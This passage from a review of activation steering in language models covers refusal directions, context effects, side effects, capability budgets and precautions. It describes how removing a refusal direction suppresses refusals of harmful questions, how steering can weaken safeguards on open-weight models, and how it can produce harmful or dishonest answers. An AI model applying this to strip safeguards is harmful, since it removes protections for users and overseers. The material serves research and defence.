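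For safety refusals, both tests held with a single direction in both models. Adding it induced refusals of harmless questions almost as well as adding larger sets of directions did, and removing it suppressed refusals of harmful questions. Safety refusal therefore has a steering dimensionality of one, which means that one suitable direction is enough. Several directions may be suitable, since different extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well, although only two of the three methods worked on Llama.

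For general refusals, even five directions did not give reliable control. On Llama, control mostly stopped improving after three directions, and removing the directions had little effect in any of the four groups of test prompts. On Qwen, removing them did change the refusals, but it also made the answers much less coherent. Removing the directions for safety refusal barely reduced general refusals. So a vector built from one kind of refusal can fail on an input that the model refuses in the same words for a different reason.

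The result for general refusals doesn't prove that they occupy more than five dimensions, because the extraction may have missed the directions that matter. The instruction to refuse also remains in the prompt, so later layers might read it again after the intervention. Some of the gap may also arise because the directions for safety refusal came from comparing different requests, while those for general refusal came from comparing different answers to the same request. Wang and colleagues tested one behaviour in two fairly small models, with 50 prompts per test group, and say the mechanism behind the difference is still unclear.

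### The same push in different contexts

Even a good direction can have different effects on different inputs because the later layers and the competing words differ. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, treat a concept as a set of words and ask how much a small push changes their total probability, P. They show that:

change in P ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

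Capacity measures how much the push changes the word scores. It is the standard deviation of the score changes, with each word weighted by its current probability. Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for concept words and 0 for all others. Alignment is the correlation between that variable and the score changes. If alignment is negative, the push lowers the probability of the concept.

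Responsiveness is 0.5 when P is 50%, but only about 0.1 when P is 1% or 99%. Adding the vector therefore has little effect when the context all but rules out the concept or when the model is already expressing it.

A vector's alignment with competing words can reverse its effect between contexts, even if it changes each word's score by the same amount in both. Suppose the target concept is "wedding", and a vector raises the score of "wedding" by 1 and "party" by 2 but leaves "report" unchanged. The vector makes "wedding" more likely where "report" is its main competitor and less likely where "party" is.

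| | "wedding" | "party" | "report" | Average rise in score | Change in probability of "wedding" per unit of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First context | 20% | 5% | 75% | 0.3 | 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.14 |
| Second context | 20% | 70% | 10% | 1.6 | 0.2 × (1 − 1.6) = −0.12 |

In the second context, "party" is already likely and gains more than "wedding" does, so "wedding" loses probability.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. When steering was weak enough to keep the text fluent, it mostly raised the probability of words that the context already supported, with about 94.5% of the added probability going to the 2.5% of words that were already most likely. The output was also sensitive to only a few directions, typically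 23 to 47 per model, or about 1% of the available dimensions, and these directions changed with the context.

The formula holds for small pushes, and the word lists represent concepts crudely, since they contain the words that appeared only in the positive examples. Saturation also can't explain the reversals in the multiple-choice studies. Those studies compared two options' scores before the model converted them into probabilities, so the score of an option already near 100% probability could still rise. Those reversals must come from the direction itself or from how later layers respond to it.

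Fan and colleagues also ruled out saturation in their test by dropping the cases in which the unsteered answer already contained the concept. Their results suggest that success depends on steering strength instead. The success rate rose and then fell as strength increased, and the range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. They trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the activations at the first few words of an answer. It scored about 0.7 on concepts it had not seen, where 1 is perfect.

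They then used its predictions to choose which strengths to try on each prompt, stopping at the first success. With up to 20 attempts, this achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength while generating about 11% as much text. It also did much better than using one strength per concept, chosen on other prompts, partly because it had up to 20 chances to succeed instead of one. The search also needs a judge to check each attempt, so it is not the same as knowing the right strength in advance.

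### Letting the strength depend on the input

Contextual Linear Activation Steering, the method by Hsu and colleagues described earlier, computes the steering strength from the activation h as c · h + b. The strength can be negative, so the method can in principle reverse the steering direction on inputs where that is necessary. This works only if a linear readout of the activation can distinguish those inputs from the others.

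The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 11 tasks with 50 test prompts each. The concept directions come from the Recursive Feature Machine.

| Direction and strength | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 70B | Llama, 8B | Llama, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept direction, contextual strength | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| Concept direction, strength scaled by a probe | 67.7 | 76.6 | 75.4 | 49.0 |
| Concept direction, fixed strength | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |
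| Random direction, contextual strength | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |
| Random direction, fixed strength | 32.0 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 |

Contextual strength recovered 61% of the accuracy that fixed-strength steering lost on Qwen, 53% on the largest Llama, 37% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and only 16% on the smallest. The gains were concentrated in certain tasks. Accuracy rose by 35 points for avoiding repetition, 34 for step-by-step reasoning and 22 for translation. It rose by only 1.5 points for positive sentiment, stayed about the same for refusing unsafe requests and fell by almost 5 points for overly elaborate vocabulary. A fixed strength already reached 82% to 95% accuracy on these last three tasks.

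It is less clear that adapting to the input causes the gains. The rival method in the second row also varies the strength with the input, using a probe at each layer to scale one shared number, and it barely improved on a fixed strength. Hsu and colleagues suggest it failed partly because the shared number can't adjust to the different activation lengths at different layers. But the fixed-strength method has the same limitation, since it uses one strength for every layer. Contextual steering learns separate settings for each layer, so some of its advantage may come from tuning the layers rather than responding to the input.

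Random directions can also steer when the strength varies. On Qwen, they scored higher than a concept direction with a fixed strength, and with contextual strength they were competitive with concept directions on six of the 11 tasks. The method reads the activation along one learned direction and writes along another, so training can apparently find a useful direction to read along even if the one it writes along is meaningless.

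Hsu and colleagues report average accuracy, not the share of inputs that moved the wrong way, so their results don't show whether contextual strength prevents these reversals. Contextual strength also can't help when an input needs a different direction, as in the example of the three activation differences. *IDEEA (2026)* identifies the use of one direction for every input as a central limitation of ordinary steering, and proposes matching activations to clusters so that the steering depends on the input.

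Shafran and Geva restrict probe training to directions that strongly affect the output. The resulting probes improved median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%. The restriction gives the vector more capacity to change the output, but a vector that stays the same for every input can still be poorly aligned with some of them.

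## What side effects and misuse does amplifying a concept risk?

A vector that reliably produces the intended behaviour can also change other behaviours. For example, steering a model to explain its refusals more clearly may also make it offer unrequested suggestions. Some side effects weaken a model's safeguards, and people can also use steering to weaken them deliberately.

### How steering one behaviour changes others

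Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects across 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to declining borderline requests. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights anyone can download. For each behaviour they computed a difference-in-means vector, and they kept it only if steering with it changed that behaviour in the intended direction, which left 47 to 52 vectors per model. They then steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4. They measured the size of a side effect as the change in another behaviour's score over the whole range of strengths.

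Each vector significantly changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. The typical change was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest was on Gemma-3-4B, where steering towards clearer explanations of refusals raised unrequested suggestions by 1.09 points. In a small control test, a random direction changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the side effects come from the particular directions and not from disturbing the model in general.

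Many side effects follow one pattern. About 64% of the variation lies along a single axis, from terse answers to fuller ones with more initiative, examples and scaffolding. A vector that makes answers fuller in one respect tends to make them fuller in others. Answer length explained at most 19% of the variation, so it doesn't account for the pattern on its own. About half of the individual side effects stayed largely unchanged after the researchers removed the shared pattern, and most of the influence on safety behaviours in the Gemma models was separate from this pattern.

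Two behaviours often affect each other differently when steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs like these.

Developers commonly check for side effects by comparing vectors, but a low cosine between a new vector and the refusal vector doesn't guarantee that the new one will leave refusals unchanged. Ong and colleagues found that the plain cosine explained 1% to 19% of the variation in side effects, depending on the model, and that the best refined version explained 23%. One reason is that a cosine gives the same prediction for each vector's effect on the other's concept, though the two effects may have opposite signs. This can't be the only reason,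 because in most pairs where both effects occurred, they had the same sign.

*How Far Can You Steer?* found a similar weakness in 1,176 tests on four models. The cosine weakly predicted whether steering one behaviour would raise or lower another (a correlation of 0.29), but its size was almost unrelated to the size of the effect (0.04). Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal vector and its measured effect on refusals. A low cosine is therefore not evidence that a vector is safe.

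### Forecasting side effects before steering

A better forecast has to account for what the later layers do to the added vector. Ong and colleagues built theirs from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. They recorded the activations at the layer where they planned to add vectors and again four or five layers later. They then fitted a table of weights W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one, and trained a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for adding vector v is:

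predicted change in a behaviour = (Wv) · r

Suppose the vectors for thoroughness and for disclosing uncertainty are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. If W turns them into (1, 0.5) and (−0.4, 1), and the probes are the same as the original vectors, the forecast is that amplifying thoroughness raises disclosure of uncertainty by 0.5, while amplifying disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.4. A cosine can't show these opposite effects because it is the same in both directions. The forecast also covers behaviours that no vector can steer, because it needs only a probe for the affected behaviour.

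The table shows how well each method ranked the side effects of a vector that the researchers had not used to build the forecast. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between vectors | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Forecast from W and the probes | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Probes applied to the real steered activations | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
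| Ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The forecast scored higher than the cosine on every model but far below the ceiling. Running the intervention and reading the real activations with the same probes barely raised the scores, so most of the error comes from the probes. These scores cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably, and they fell to between 0.22 and 0.30 across all 67.

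Among the 10% of side effects that the forecast ranked as largest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would rise or fall in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The plain cosine was right in 66% to 75% of cases on this test, and its difference from the forecast was within the statistical uncertainty on each model. The forecast has clearer advantages in ranking and coverage.

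The forecast is weak at predicting the size of side effects. Some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering, and ranking behaviours by their average sensitivity identified the largest side effects better, though it requires measuring many steered answers first. Of the five behaviours that the forecast ranked highest for a vector, 25% to 34% were among the most affected, compared with 42% to 54% for the ranking by average sensitivity. The forecast is also unreliable for safety. In both of the models for which Ong and colleagues give figures, it ranked the effects on ten safety behaviours less accurately than average sensitivity did.

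All of this depends on the judge model's scores. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with it, but a human rater, one of the researchers, agreed well with it on only four of the 15 behaviours checked.

### Setting a budget for lost capability

A developer can also decide in advance how much capability to give up. *How Far Can You Steer?* limits the loss to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). It covers seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility.

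The search picks the layer by behaviour alone, then picks the strength that changes the behaviour most without exceeding the budget. A strength passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval stays within the budget on all three tests. For example, if accuracy on one test falls by 0.8 points, with an interval from a loss of 2.1 to a gain of 0.5, the strength fails the 1-point budget on that test but passes the 3-point one. If no strength passes, the search leaves the model unsteered.

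The study then froze each setting and tested it on new questions. The gain in the behaviour hardly changed, averaging 12.5 points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on the new ones. Capability held up less well. The search covered 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, and this many had a usable setting at each budget:

| Budget | Steered at all | Kept both the behaviour and the capability on new questions |
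|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

Some failures to meet the 1-point budget are probably noise. If steering changes whether 5% of 1,500 answers are correct, and half of those changes are improvements, accuracy stays the same. But the confidence interval for the change in accuracy still extends about 1.1 points below zero, which exceeds the budget.

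The usable range differs between models. Each gain below is the rise in the probability of the intended answer, averaged over the behaviours and budgets.

| Model | Layers chosen | Average gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 11–13 of 32 | 16.8 points |
| Mistral, 7B | 13–15 of 32 | 16.3 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12–16 of 32 | 8.8 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 17–19 of 28 | 8.1 points |

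A large gain doesn't make a setting dependable. Llama 2 had the largest average gain, but none of its three settings at the 1-point budget survived, while four of Mistral's five did. At 3 points, 12 of Qwen's 14 settings and 8 of Mistral's 14 survived. The best layer in Llama 3.1 also differed by behaviour, at 12 for preferring immediate rewards and 16 for sycophancy. In free text, only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions.

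The study tested whether the concept vectors caused the gains by comparing them with three kinds of control direction: random directions of the same length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and random directions scaled to disturb unrelated prompts as much as the concept vectors did. The average gain from each control was close to zero. On Llama 3.1, though, the concept vectors clearly outperformed the shuffled-label vectors, which are built from the same examples, in only 53% of settings.

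The 3-point budget limits only the kind of damage it measures. At that budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. The maths test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 settings, so the average is more informative than any single result. Llama 3.1 also produced some answers that never ended, a failure that multiple-choice tests can't detect.

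*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same trade-off for 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. It counted losses in fluency, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, safety, bias and truthfulness. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger combined loss. Some steering methods beat prompting on AxBench, but this may be partly because AxBench doesn't count some losses. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the concept, and methods that train the intervention had a better trade-off than those that don't.

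### Why a strong push does damage

Part of the explanation is that a large added vector crowds out everything else in the activation, as the length and angle example showed. The vector can also push the activation outside the range the later layers were trained on. Suppose activations typically vary by 10 along one direction and by 0.1 along another. A push of length 1 is a tenth of the normal variation along the first direction but ten times the normal variation along the second. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) accounts for this variation when it looks for the least disruptive way to turn an activation to a chosen alignment with the concept.

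Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn the idea into a formula. They take a prompt with two opposite answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. "Preference" is the log-odds of the favourable review over the unfavourable one. "Utility" is the log-odds that the model writes either of the two instead of something else. Both depend on a validity factor D, which is 1 when the activation is in the familiar range and falls as the strength m takes it further away:

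D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

preference = (a·m + b) · D(m) + c

utility = d · D(m) + e

Here m₀ is the strength at which the activation is in the familiar range, L and p set how fast validity falls, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. With a = 1, L = 4, p = 0.5 and the constants m₀, b and c at zero, the formula gives:

| Strength | Preference | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
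| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 1.94 | 0.24 |

Raising the strength from 4 to 8 increases preference only slightly but nearly halves validity. Xu and colleagues found curves of this shape on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the formula explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. LoRA and direct weight changes produced similar curves when scaled up, so the trade-off isn't specific to concept vectors.

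Xu and colleagues used the curves to infer how far activations were from a familiar region instead of measuring the distance, so a close fit does not show that activations left that region. The formula also has enough adjustable constants to fit many smooth curves. Their utility measure counts only two reference answers, so a good review worded differently would count as a loss of utility.

In other results, quality fell abruptly as strength increased. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 answers from Qwen3.5-27B were coherent at a strength of 1, but only 63 were coherent at a strength of 3 and only 4 at a strength of 5. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), amplifying a personality trait made Qwen2.5-7B incoherent at lower strengths than suppressing it did, and coherence fell more steeply. This fits the explanation above if suppression moves the model towards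 ordinary, neutral answers and amplification moves it towards extreme ones that were rare in training.

Leaving the familiar range can't explain all the side effects, however. Ong and colleagues generally used strengths that raised perplexity by no more than 20%, and still found dozens of side effects per vector. These effects occurred in fluent text, which suggests that later layers use the same direction for several behaviours.

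### Misuse

The same operation can amplify both wanted and unwanted concepts. Beaglehole and colleagues used one formula to steer Llama towards Shakespearean English and towards harmful or dishonest answers, changing only the vectors and the strength. A vector can also suppress a concept instead of amplifying it, so one that a developer uses to strengthen a safeguard could help someone else weaken it.

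Amplifying a concept can also weaken a safeguard by accident. Ong and colleagues cite studies in which steering towards harmless compliance, or towards a particular output style, made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. But Tang and colleagues' hallucination vector made a model much more resistant to attacks. A developer can't tell from a concept's name whether amplifying it will weaken or strengthen a model's safeguards.

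Steering requires access to the model's activations while it runs, which people have if they download the weights but not if they only use a chat window. The concern about misuse is therefore greatest for open-weight models, whose developers can't take back the weights after release. People with the weights can also undo safeguards by fine-tuning the model, but steering needs less computation and often fewer examples.

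Ong and colleagues argue that their forecasts give attackers little extra help, since anyone able to use them already has the weights. This seems right, because an attacker can steer the model and look at the result. The forecasts are more useful to a developer who steers towards something harmless and wants to know which safeguards to check.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* recommends access controls for deployed steering. A company that hosts the model can enforce these controls and limit which concepts and strengths customers may choose. Nobody can enforce them on a downloaded copy, because its user can leave out any detector or cap. The precautions below therefore mainly prevent accidents.

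### Measuring side effects before use

Measurement works well for the side effects a developer tests for. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, most settings at the 3-point budget held up on new questions, but the loss in mathematics shows that a short list of tests can miss side effects. A forecast can help a developer choose what else to test, but forecasts have a weak record on safety and on the size of side effects. A developer should therefore also test the behaviours that most vectors affect, and should test refusals regardless of the forecast.

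Side effects can also depend on the language of the prompt. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on English prompts, then tested it at that strength in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept often appeared as strongly as in English, but the answers were less relevant and less fluent. A developer who tests only in English could underestimate the side effects for people who use other languages.

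### Steering only when a detector fires

A detector can limit steering to the inputs that need it. Conditional Activation Steering, which Bartoszcze and colleagues describe in their survey, compares the activation with a "condition vector" and steers only if their cosine similarity is high enough. A developer can combine conditions, for example to make a model refuse legal and medical questions but answer others normally. The survey reports that this gives better security and performance than constant steering.

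Suppose steering lowers accuracy in mathematics by 10 points. If it is applied only when a detector fires, and the detector fires on 2% of maths questions, the average loss falls to about 0.2 points. The side effects are as large as before on the inputs where the detector fires. The detector can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, as some of the hallucination detectors did.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) weakens steering on unfamiliar prompts. It scores each prompt by how little support it has in the data used to build the vector. Steering stays at full strength up to a chosen percentile of the scores for reference prompts, then weakens steadily and stops when a prompt scores higher than all of them. If the chosen percentile is the 80th, a prompt at the 90th gets half the strength. This rule is sensible for a vector that changes style, but for one that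 strengthens refusals, it could switch off the protection on the unusual requests that the developer didn't foresee.

The comparison by Yang and colleagues includes a method that varies steering strength from token to token. On Gemma-2-9B, it raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average loss of 0.12 on the normalised side-effect measures. Despite this strong effect, it didn't give a better trade-off than prompting. This is only weak evidence about detectors, because adjusting the strength for each token is a different task from deciding whether a prompt needs steering at all.

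### Capping the strength

Capping the steering strength can prevent the collapse into gibberish, but it is hard to choose a cap that works everywhere. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the way strength is currently tuned as ad hoc. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* states the strength as a share of the activation's length, which makes it easier to compare between layers, but no single share is safe for every model and behaviour. In the study by Ong and colleagues, the largest push that kept the text fluent was between 0.8% and 6% of a typical activation's length on Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behaviour, and between 30% and 80% on Qwen2.5-7B. A 10% cap would therefore be too high for Gemma and would prevent most useful steering on Qwen.

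The cap also depends on how the developer measures damage. In *Steering at the Source*, scores on IFEval, an instruction-following test, missed the early stages of incoherence, and perplexity didn't fully match the difference between amplifying and suppressing a trait. A developer who relied on either measure alone could set the cap too high.

Steering can also limit where the activation ends up instead of how hard it is pushed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared a fixed push with two methods that steer towards a target. On Qwen3.6-27B, answers became less coherent as the fixed push got stronger, while the target-based methods shifted the activations in a more controlled way. However, the cross-entropy of the target-based methods' answers stayed well above that of the well-behaved baseline, meaning their text was less predictable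 to the model.
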